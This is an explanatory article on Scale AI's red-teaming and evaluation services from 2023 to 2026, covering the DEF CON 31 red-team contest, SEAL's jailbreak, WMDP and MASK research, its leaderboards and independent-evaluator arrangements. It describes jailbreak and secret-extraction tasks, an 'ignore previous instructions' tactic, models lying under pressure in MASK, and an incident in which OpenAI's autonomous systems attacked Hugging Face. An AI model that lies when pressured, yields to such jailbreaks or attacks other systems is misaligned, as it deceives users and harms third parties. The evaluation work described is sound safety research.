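# Scale AI's red-teaming and evaluation services for frontier AI labs, 2023 to 2025

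## How Scale AI became a contracted evaluator

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers. Between 2023 and 2025 it also began testing AI models. It supplied the platform for a public testing event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference and opened a research lab for safety and evaluation. It published rankings of language models, co-created a difficult exam for them called Humanity's Last Exam, and signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. Several of the companies whose models it tested also bought its data.

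Supplying data was Scale AI's older business and was still its main one in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In August 2023 Scale AI named OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic as companies it served as a "data partner". OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. That December Alexandr Wang (2023), Scale's founder and chief executive, claimed in a *Written Statement* to a Senate forum that Scale's work powered every leading language model, through fine-tuning data, red-teaming or testing. Brennan, testifying for Scale before the House Judiciary Committee, said much the same of "nearly all" the leading models. Both statements would be true of a lab that bought only data, because they list data, red-teaming and testing as alternatives. Scale AI did name one buyer of tests,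 OpenAI, which it said was already using its testing product for red-teaming when the product launched in August 2023.

### Ratings, red-teaming and benchmarks

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers have people write good answers to sample prompts, which the model learns to imitate. People also compare the model's own answers and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjusts the language model until its answers earn high predicted scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model learns to produce whatever the guidelines tell the raters to prefer. Scale AI's *Test and Evaluation Vision*, its August 2023 proposal for how the industry should test models, cites Llama 2, which Meta trained with one reward model for helpfulness and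 another for safety because the two aims can conflict.

Testing a model with human graders is much like rating its answers for training. In both, a person reads an answer and scores it against written guidelines, but in testing the score goes into a report instead of a training run. A company that already recruits and pays raters can sell both services.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults. A red teamer might pose as a novelist to get weapon instructions from a chatbot, and try another disguise if that fails. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare models. Benchmarks are easy to rerun, but they become less reliable once the questions appear in a model's training data, because the model can then score well from memory. This problem is known as contamination. Evaluators guard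 against it with a private test set, which they keep unpublished so that developers cannot train on it.

Test results can affect more than marketing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that commit them to certain actions if a model scores high on a test of dangerous abilities, according to *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

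### What a lab buys

AI developers typically set their safety guidelines and evaluation criteria in-house, and many then hire Scale AI to have experts apply them, according to *SEAL* (2023), the company's announcement of its research lab. For example, a lab that wants to know whether its next model gives unsafe medical advice usually decides for itself which answers count as failures.

Scale AI supplies the people and much of the test material. On its product page, it advertises thousands of trained red teamers, libraries of known tactics and harms, and proprietary sets of hostile prompts for scanning a model systematically. It also offers proprietary question sets, which it presents as a remedy for tests that models have already learned too well. Scale runs the quality checks on its raters. Red teamers must be trustworthy as well as skilled, because they often handle unreleased models that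 have not yet had safety training.

Scale gives the results to the developer, broken down by skill, type of harm and model version. The product, as Scale describes it, does not include publication. If the tests expose a weakness, the customer can order a custom question set that probes it further, and then new training data to repair it. Scale's slides in a July 2024 presentation on the website of the law firm DLA Piper (2024) call red-teaming "a driver of the data flywheel". This is convenient for a lab that wants a better model, because the firm that finds the fault also employs people who can write the corrective examples. An outsider who wants to know how safe the model is has more reason to worry, because Scale earns more by finding faults that new data can fix, and the customer can keep the findings to itself.

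Scale's August 2023 proposal made these services part of a larger scheme. A developer would rerun a fixed set of prompts on every new version to catch anything that had got worse. At major checkpoints, experts would explore the model's strengths and weaknesses and write a report card. Shortly before release, the model would have to reach a preset standard on a set of common tests, a step Scale calls certification. After release, software would scan all the model's answers, or a rolling sample, and pass suspicious ones to a human reviewer. Alongside these checks, experts and automated attacks would red-team the model, targeting one kind of harm, adapting to the model's responses and recording each failure. The failures would join a permanent set of hostile prompts, and the developer would patch the model with further training.

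Scale also wanted a third party to red-team the models of all participating labs and warn every lab of new weaknesses, because an attack that works on one model sometimes works on others. Red teamers would earn more for more valuable discoveries, as in software bug bounty programmes. Outside organisations would also check deployed models against industry standards and issue certificates.

Scale AI counted itself among those outside organisations, as a supplier of data and fine-tuning and, "most importantly", of expert red-teaming and evaluation. The proposal contains no rule for keeping evaluation separate from the supply of data and fine-tuning. It also rests on the premise that the best overall judgement of a model still needs human experts, whose work Scale sold. That premise may well have been right in 2023.

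### SEAL and the case for common criteria

Three months later Scale founded SEAL, its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, headed by Summer Yue, who had led RLHF research for Google's chatbot Bard. In the announcement, Scale described three problems with labs writing their own criteria. Writing guidelines from scratch and applying them consistently takes a lot of labour, which slows the labs down. Guidelines written with little outside comment may miss important dangers. Labs also duplicate one another's safety requirements with slight variations, which makes the results inconsistent and the process opaque.

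Scale was criticising a practice it was paid to carry out, and the criticism is sound. Inconsistent standards for what counts as a failure matter most to anyone comparing models. If one lab counts a vague hint about a poison as a failure and another doesn't, nobody can directly compare their failure rates.

Scale planned to address this with a suite of evaluation products for many developers, starting with dangers that President Biden's executive order on AI had singled out: help with dangerous biological materials, cyberattacks and deceptive generated content. SEAL would work with standard-setting bodies on benchmarks and study how to make test results reproducible and how to use models as red teamers and graders. *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a paper on Scale's research site, develops this use of models into a hybrid method, in which AI assistance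 makes human evaluation cheaper and easier to extend.

Common criteria would address the inconsistency, but they would also mean that one of the labs' suppliers, instead of the labs themselves, wrote the rules. The criteria were optional, since Scale promised to keep selling customised evaluations.

### Agreements with governments

Working with governments could in principle avoid this dependence on the labs, because a public body could help write the tests. In February 2024 Scale AI announced work for the US Department of Defense on a framework for testing language models, with benchmarks built around military uses. The department was acting as a buyer, checking tools for its own use. FedScoop described the work as a one-year contract.

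FedScoop reported that Scale's February 2025 agreement with the US AI Safety Institute made it the first third-party evaluator, meaning a tester other than the developer, authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf. OpenAI and Anthropic had had direct testing agreements with the institute since August 2024. Under the terms Scale AI announced, SEAL and the institute would develop new tests together. Developers of any size could then have their models tested once by Scale and choose whether to share the results with the US institute and its counterparts abroad. The government would avoid the cost of building its own testing facilities.

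The scheme was entirely voluntary. A developer could decline the test or keep a bad result private, so any results that reached the institute would probably make the field look better than it was. The proposed subjects were also fairly harmless. The announcement names mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible domains, and compares the tests to college readiness exams. It does not list biological weapons, cyberattacks or deception, although SEAL had already helped to build a test of hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. The wording left room for other subjects, but a developer could have completed the testing as announced and learned only how capable its model was.

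In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 CAISI was relying on direct agreements with the largest developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. These allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. Scale does not appear in that account. This does not show that Scale's agreement had lapsed, since it was for developers that did not work directly with the institute. But the government had kept direct responsibility for arranging tests of the most powerful models, which matter most for safety.

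In October 2025, Scale signed a memorandum of understanding with the Korea AI Safety Institute. The agreement covers joint research, new benchmarks, shared safety standards and advice on South Korea's AI Basic Act. It also covers red-teaming and shared threat models, which describe who might attack a system and how (Scale AI, 2025). The announcement sets out a framework for cooperation but does not include a service through which developers could submit models or a timetable for results.

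### From SEAL to Scale Labs

In March 2026 Scale folded SEAL's work into a broader research group, Scale Labs. According to Liu (2026), in *Introducing Scale Labs*, the group covers safety testing, AI agents, methods for training models after their initial phase, and the use of AI inside businesses. Evaluation and risk remained part of the work, but SEAL, which began with safety in its name, now belonged to something closer to a general research department. Liu's examples of SEAL's earlier benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam and the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, and Liu attributes none of them to joint work with the US institute. This is weak evidence that the 2025 agreement had not produced a finished benchmark, since a government benchmark would have been an obvious example to include, but a list of highlights can leave things out.

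Liu also claimed that leading labs cite SEAL benchmarks in their system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Liu's post includes no specific example of such a card. The most concrete endorsement in the post is that OpenAI now recommends SWE-Bench Pro in place of an older coding benchmark.

Even many citations of Scale's benchmarks would show only that labs find its questions useful, because a lab can run a published benchmark on its own model and report the score without anyone from Scale seeing the model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a nonprofit's questionnaire for AI companies, OpenAI said that the US and UK institutes and three specialist groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, had tested its models before release. It introduced the three groups with "such as", so Scale's absence does not rule out a role.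 OpenAI describes its independent assessments as open-ended testing in which "outside teams apply their own methods", whereas in the contracts that Scale described in 2023, Scale's experts applied the lab's methods.

### The embedded evaluators of 2026

By late 2026 some of those specialist groups were asking for much more than early access to a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that serious harm can begin long before release, while a company is using a model internally, and that much of the risk lies in the company's own monitoring and procedures. Testing the final version misses both problems. Apollo's example was an incident that year in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose at a much earlier stage of development than outside testers usually examine.

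Anthropic responded first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) said that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team of six works in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with tools similar to those Anthropic's own risk assessors use. METR publishes its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

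In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe the evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly how much to take on trust. Scale's testing product gives the public no comparable information.

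Anthropic also required evaluators to be independent, with no equity in the company they evaluate and no financial or operational dependence on it. A commercial firm can apparently qualify, because Anthropic's evaluators include the consultancy Accenture. A company that mainly sells data to labs would find it harder to qualify, at least at any lab that is a large customer. Scale counted Anthropic among its data clients in 2023.

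OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, but not Scale. The terms vary by assessor and are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. The nonprofit has six weeks of access to a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce keeps editorial control, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

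Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger team, six people for four months, with the same right to explain publicly what limited their work. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Critics thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

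Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is the most similar to Scale's business. Goodfire's researchers will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training, mainly so that OpenAI's staff can use the findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz said this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns as the work proceeds.

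## Red-teaming at DEF CON and SEAL's safety tests

Scale's reports on its private red-teaming go to the labs that pay for them. In August 2023, the public could see its testing platform at work in the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. More than two thousand people took part in the contest, trying to make leading chatbots misbehave.

AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organised the DEF CON red-teaming event with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. SeedAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider access to AI, brought in students and community organisations. Humane Intelligence, which reviews AI products for social harms, led the design of the tasks. The White House announced the event in May, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy helped design it, according to Mislove's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel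 AI Risks* (2023). The organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), lists eight developers whose models were tested: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

Sven Cattell, AI Village's founder, writes in the group's *Generative Red Team Recap* that developers lost interest in the contest once people began posting ChatGPT's failures online, and that by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel it. A trial with college students at the SXSW festival in March, followed by White House support, brought the developers back. Under the final terms, participants would not know whose model they were attacking.

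Scale got the job because of its data business. The organisers needed to store the models' access keys securely, and the keys had to keep working after thousands of requests for offensive material. Cattell wrote that most of the developers were already Scale customers, and Scale already stored similar keys for its RLHF work.

### Fifty minutes at a laptop

Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops and could attempt any of 21 tasks. One task was to extract a hidden credit card number from the model. Others were to make the model get a sum wrong, invent a law, or describe a mountain range that does not exist. On Scale's platform, the participant picked a task, chatted with an unnamed model, and submitted the conversation for grading if the model seemed to fail. Successful submissions earned points towards a place on a leaderboard. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* (2023) reports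 that there were seven judges.

The judges were independent of Scale, and Humane Intelligence designed the tasks with the developers, the White House and civil society groups. The contest therefore tested Scale's software and connections, and gives little evidence of how well Scale itself evaluates models.

Judging was difficult. One task was to make a model assert that some group of people is less valuable than another, and a participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. The judges disagreed over whether this was a failure, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. Some thought the model had only described the profession's value to society. At a rehearsal in July, Cattell had lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions, and concluded that a final grade needed more than one person.

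The platform also had trouble on the first day, 11 August. Cattell wrote that it worked poorly on DEF CON's congested network, which dropped a lot of traffic, and that the site was "slow and frustrating for users". Some early logins used up a registration code without creating an account. One of the platform's main maintainers replied in *DEF CON 31 AIV Post Mortem* (2024), reporting long delays between 12:00 and 14:30, which the team fixed by putting a relay server in front of the platform. The network failed completely for about 15 minutes at around 15:30, and the maintainer suspected that DEF CON's own network was throttling traffic. Both accounts say that a fault put some users' login details into web addresses, where server logs could store them, and that staff later cleaned the logs.

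The maintainer defended the platform by pointing out that only 390 of the day's 134,500 requests had ended in a server error. That count excludes slow page loads and requests lost on the conference network before they reached the server, so it doesn't really address Cattell's point. Every delay meant fewer attempts for someone with 50 minutes.

### What the contest found

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with the models, which the press release's headline rounds up to "more than 165,000". The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these, and 2,702 (42%) were accepted, although the slides give the rate as 45.39%.

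Acceptance rates varied widely by task. The table takes its conversation counts from the slides and its acceptance rates from the organisers' later report, as given in The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024).

| What the participant had to get from the model | Conversations | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer in mathematics | 1,668 | 76% |
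| A made-up place, presented as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| False information about US law | 435 | 45% |
| Unequal treatment from overcorrecting for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| A claim that some group is less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Models were also poor at protecting secret information. More than half of the submissions succeeded in the tasks of extracting a credit card number and getting administrator rights on a fictitious company's network. Well-known tricks did much worse. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, for example, failed in all 580 tries.

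Asking a question that contained a false assumption worked far better. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot described the country's large ore reserves, although Qatar is not a significant producer. The organisers' report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), concluded that people can unintentionally mislead a model and then themselves. This was probably the contest's most useful result, because ordinary users make false assumptions much more often than they attempt a hack.

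### Why the contest could not measure failure rates

A list of accepted failures proves that a model has faults, but anyone deciding whether to use the model also needs to know how many attempts the red teamers made. Ten failures in 20 attempts is a failure rate of 50%, while ten in 1,000 is 1%.

The Las Vegas percentages measure how often judges accepted participants' claims, not how often the chatbots failed. For mathematics, judges accepted 76% of claims. Participants submitted only about 37% of their conversations, the ones they thought had worked, and a single conversation could contain several attempts. The figures also depend on the attacker. The winner, a Stanford computer science student who entered five times, had 21 of 24 submissions accepted.

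No one could use the results to tell which developers' models were safer. The published data did not identify which company's model had produced each answer, and the models were not directly comparable, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra safety filters. Cattell told CyberScoop that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like". The report's five authors included staff from Cohere and Google, which had models in the contest, and all the partners received the report before publication. The authors said that they had worked independently, and they had little opportunity to favour an employer because the developers' names were removed.

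### The 2024 rules

The following year, AI Village changed the contest to require participants to submit a set of examples that showed a statistical tendency to fail. Its *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explained that a developer can dismiss any single bad answer as a fluke, because nobody expects a model to be right every time.

They all attacked one named model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran with a safety filter called WildGuard. To count as a flaw, the model's behavior had to depart significantly from its model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model should and should not do. According to the card, for instance, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single failure to refuse would not disprove that claim, but a refusal rate of 80% over a few hundred fair examples would. Two other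 companies, Dreadnode and Bugcrowd, supplied the platform this time.

The new standard was hard to meet. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they contained only one example of a known kind of failure. To keep people interested, the judges introduced a $50 prize for a good single example, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then submitted so many one-off jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards by hiding what the user wants) that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

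Colin Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single submission by asking OLMo for help with laws that did not exist. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Shea-Blymyer describes submitting eight prompts that reliably produced false legal information, and learning from the judges that the larger prize required 20. After the full submission, OLMo's developer added a warning to the model card that the model's answers do not replace professional advice. The 2023 contest had also found invented laws, but only as single examples from unnamed models, so no particular developer had a claim to correct.

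The platform logged every prompt and response, so participants could not show the judges ten failures and hide 990 successes. But the method depends on what the model card claims. The organisers deliberately wrote claims that no model could meet, and a developer with a vaguer card would have fewer flaws to admit. The test set-up can also skew the results. While processing reports, the judges discovered that the event's version of WildGuard was more permissive than they had expected, which made jailbreaks easier.

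### SEAL's tests of attacks and hazardous knowledge

Two papers that SEAL, Scale's safety lab, released in 2024 studied attacks on AI models. The paper on MHJ, a collection of jailbreaks by human testers, found that models' defences could not yet withstand people who attacked over several turns of conversation. The BrowserART paper found that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to jailbreak when they operated a web browser as agents.

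SEAL also built benchmarks with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. One of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is an indirect test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A public exam on weapon-making, with its answer key, could help the same person, so the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as the general science that someone would have to learn first.

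Academics and technical consultants wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. (Later descriptions of the benchmark give 3,668.) At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that seemed too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues gave two models 122 of the removed questions, all on biology, and the models scored about as well on them as on the public biology questions. This is decent evidence that the public questions work as a stand-in for the sensitive ones, although the test covered only one subject and two fairly small models.

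The benchmark was also meant to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, a process called unlearning. The paper's own method, CUT, compares a model's internal activity when a prompt calls it a novice in, say, bioterrorism with its activity when the prompt calls it an expert. The difference gives a direction from expert to novice. CUT then trains the model to shift its activity in that direction on hazardous text, while keeping its activity on harmless text as close as possible to the original. The training minimises L = L_forget + α·L_retain, where L_forget is the distance from the novice-like activity on hazardous text, L_retain is the change in activity on harmless text, and α sets the weight of L_retain.

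The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. Every WMDP question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a common test of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

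Both models scored little better than chance on the hazardous subjects afterward and, on average, lost little general knowledge. But Zephyr's scores dropped sharply on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security, so the method had also removed introductory knowledge that students and defenders need. The evidence that the hazardous knowledge was gone is mixed. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity recovered the answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated jailbreak also failed against the altered Yi-34B, but the researchers tried it on just one prompt from each subject.

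WMDP measures only what a model knows, so a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Li and colleagues say that such a model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A low score is more informative, since a model without the basic knowledge probably can't help much. The test also doesn't measure refusals, so a model that answers every question correctly might still decline to help a user who asks for a weapon, and one that knows less might tell anyone all of it.

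Researchers were still using the WMDP benchmark in late 2026. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) applied a new unlearning method to two small models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B. The method lowered both models' WMDP scores more than an established method did and left them with slightly better general knowledge. WMDP is well suited to testing unlearning because the test compares two versions of the same model. It is less reliable for judging a new frontier model, because the questions are public and may have been in the model's training data.

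### MASK and lying under pressure

Tests of whether a model tells the truth often measure how much it knows. A model may fail by repeating a popular myth because it has the facts wrong, and a larger model will do better without being any more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), also a joint project of CAIS and Scale, measured honesty separately from knowledge by comparing what a model says under pressure with what the same model says when it has no reason to lie.

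MASK counts a model as lying when its statement (S) differs from its belief (B), and as inaccurate when B differs from the truth. "Belief" here means an answer that the model gives consistently. For example, a model lies if it correctly answers a neutral question by saying that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, but writes that the rate was below 5% when prompted to act as a politician's press officer. If it had said 4% both times, it would have been wrong but honest. The researchers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record no belief and do not count a lie.

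The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of them in a private test set. People wrote the pressure prompts because model-written ones were repetitive and poor. A second model identifies the position each answer takes, and a program then compares the positions.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose scores they list, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Telling a model to be honest helped only a little, raising the honesty scores of two small Llama models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points.

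The published honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can score well by dodging questions, which is better than lying but still leaves users without the answer they needed. No model stated its belief openly in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's examples ended in an evasion, a refusal or no clear belief.

The automated grading agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. The grading is therefore accurate enough to detect large differences, such as the gap between Claude and Grok, but not the 0.2-point difference between OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

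Not all of this is clearly lying in the ordinary sense. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of prompt, which include requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and outright requests for disinformation. A model that complies is doing something harmful, but it is following an instruction to write falsehoods, and the user may know they are false. Ren and colleagues built the intent to deceive into the scenarios and did not check for it in each answer. MASK therefore measures how readily a model will write falsehoods when pushed to, and is much weaker evidence of whether it would deceive its own user unprompted. It also ignores omissions, so a model that misled people only by leaving things out would get a perfect score.

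The scores cover models released up to early 2025 and are a poor guide to models of late 2026. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty largely to design decisions and fine-tuning, which a developer can change from one version to the next.

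## The SEAL leaderboards and conflicts of interest

SEAL built WMDP and MASK with a nonprofit partner, but the SEAL Leaderboards, launched on 29 May 2024, were Scale's own project. They ranked language models on coding, mathematics, following instructions and working in several languages. According to Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), experts in each subject wrote the prompts from scratch, and graders had to pass interviews and trial tasks to which Scale already knew the answers. Scale then reviewed the prompts and grades in several rounds and kept the prompts unpublished.

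For the coding leaderboard, graders compared every pair of models on at least 50 randomly chosen prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024).

| Subject | Leading scores at launch |
|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-4 Turbo Preview 1155, GPT-4o 1144, Gemini 1.5 Pro 1112 |
| Several languages | GPT-4o 1139, Gemini 1.5 Pro 1129 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o 88.57, GPT-4 Turbo Preview 87.64, Llama 3 70B 85.55 |
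| Mathematics | Claude 3 Opus 95.19, GPT-4 Turbo Preview 95.10, GPT-4o 94.85 |

Scale treated the three coding leaders as tied because the differences were within the margin of error. Claude led in mathematics by 0.09 percentage points, or about one question in a thousand, though SiliconANGLE called its first place "undisputed".

### The rule on first-time entries

To test a closed model, evaluators have to send every question to the developer's servers. The developer can store the questions, pay people to write good answers and train its next model on them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues contrasts this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose candidates forget most of what they read. Models with downloadable weights don't pose this problem, since evaluators can run them on their own machines.

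Scale responded by admitting a model to a ranking, by default, only the first time its developer received that ranking's prompts. If Scale tested a lab's model in May, the lab had seen the prompts, and a model it released in August could not enter until Scale had written new ones. Scale planned to refresh the rankings several times a year. It also allowed exceptions for major launches where it thought the risk was low, but those models would appear greyed out, with a warning.

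This rule is sensible and stricter than those of most public benchmarks. But the exception covers the launches readers most want to see, and Scale alone judges the risk.

The rule also covers only what developers learn from being tested, but Scale was selling them evaluations in the same subjects. At a machine learning conference, SEAL's head presented prompt sets for instruction following, coding, mathematics, multilingual ability and safety, along with a platform where developers could study their models' results (Yue, in *Trustworthy human evaluations for Large Language Models*). The platform would warn them of possible overfitting, in which a model is fitted so closely to a test that its score overstates its general ability. Yue does not say in the abstract whether customers would see the leaderboards' own prompts.

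### GSM1k and the case for secret questions

The mathematics ranking used GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems that Scale had commissioned to test whether models had memorised GSM8k, a public benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021. If a model does much better on GSM8k than on new problems of equal difficulty, its GSM8k score is probably inflated.

The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, gave each writer three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve and asked for a new problem that took as many. Writers could not use chatbots. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 survived this check and a final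 audit. The team then dropped more to make the answers about as large as GSM8k's, which left 1,250 problems in the first version of the paper and 1,205 in a later one.

The matching seems to have worked. When crowdworkers saw four old problems and a new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. The researchers also tested two models trained only on data from before 2021, which could not have included GSM8k, and found almost no difference in scores between the sets. This adds little evidence, because both models got more than 90% of the problems wrong on either set, so their scores could hardly have dropped on the new one.

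In the first version of the paper, the largest drop on the new problems was 13 percentage points. In the later version it was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which fell from 43.7% to 35.7%. A version of Mistral trained for mathematics fell from 82.6% to 75.4%, and Microsoft's Phi-2 from 56.6% to 50.4%. Between versions, the researchers raised the limit on a model's answer from 256 to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Under the old limit, a model that ran out of space before reaching its answer got no credit, so some early scores may have been low because of long working rather than bad arithmetic.

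Prompt format also affected the rankings. In the early results, GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on GSM1k by 89.8% to 82.5% with the standard prompt, but lost by 84.9% to 85.7% with a different one. A 0.09-point lead on the same kind of test therefore doesn't show which model is better at arithmetic.

To look for memorisation directly, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would generate GSM8k's own text. For a problem with c characters, they calculated

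(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A high value suggests that the model has seen the problem before. Models with higher values tended to lose more on the new problems, but the correlation was only 0.36. The mathematics version of Mistral had lost a lot although it showed little sign of having seen the text. The researchers suggest that developers can also inflate a score by collecting training data that resembles a benchmark, or by keeping whichever version of a model does best on it.

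Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop developers from collecting similar data, and Scale was in the business of selling data.

The frontier models did about equally well on both sets. GPT-4 scored 91.0% on the old problems and 91.8% on the new ones, and Claude 3 Opus also gained slightly. The researchers thought the strongest models had learned to do arithmetic, whether or not they had seen the test. GSM1k is good evidence for keeping test questions secret in general, but secrecy hardly changed the scores of the models at the top of Scale's ranking in this subject.

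### Bansal and Maini's objection

In November 2024, Bansal and Maini argued in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that secret tests had replaced one problem with another, because a company that sells training data to a lab has a financial reason to design tests on which that lab does well. They proposed that such evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests and separate the two businesses internally, as banks must. Maini had a different kind of interest as a researcher at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data.

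Scale sold data to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so a ranking that favoured one of them would have annoyed the others. Scale still had an incentive to favour customers over other developers. Customers took the top places at launch, but they also made the strongest models, so the results can't show whether the rankings were biased.

Bansal and Maini also worry that a company could unintentionally favour models trained on data from its own workers. Suppose the workers like answers that open with a short summary. They write training answers in that style, and the lab's model learns it. If the same workers later grade the model, they will rate its answers highly because the answers match their own style.

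Bansal and Maini simulated two data companies with language models to estimate the size of this effect. GPT-4o stood in for the workers of company Alpha, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for those of company Beta. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on Alpha's answers (model A) and another on Beta's (model B). They then had both models respond to 805 new prompts and used GPT-4o and Claude to judge which response was better.

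| Judge | Preferred model A | Preferred model B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Alpha) | 407 | 396 |
| Claude (Beta) | 314 | 489 |

GPT-4o rated the models about equal, while Claude chose the one trained on its own answers 61% of the time. With about 800 comparisons per judge, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

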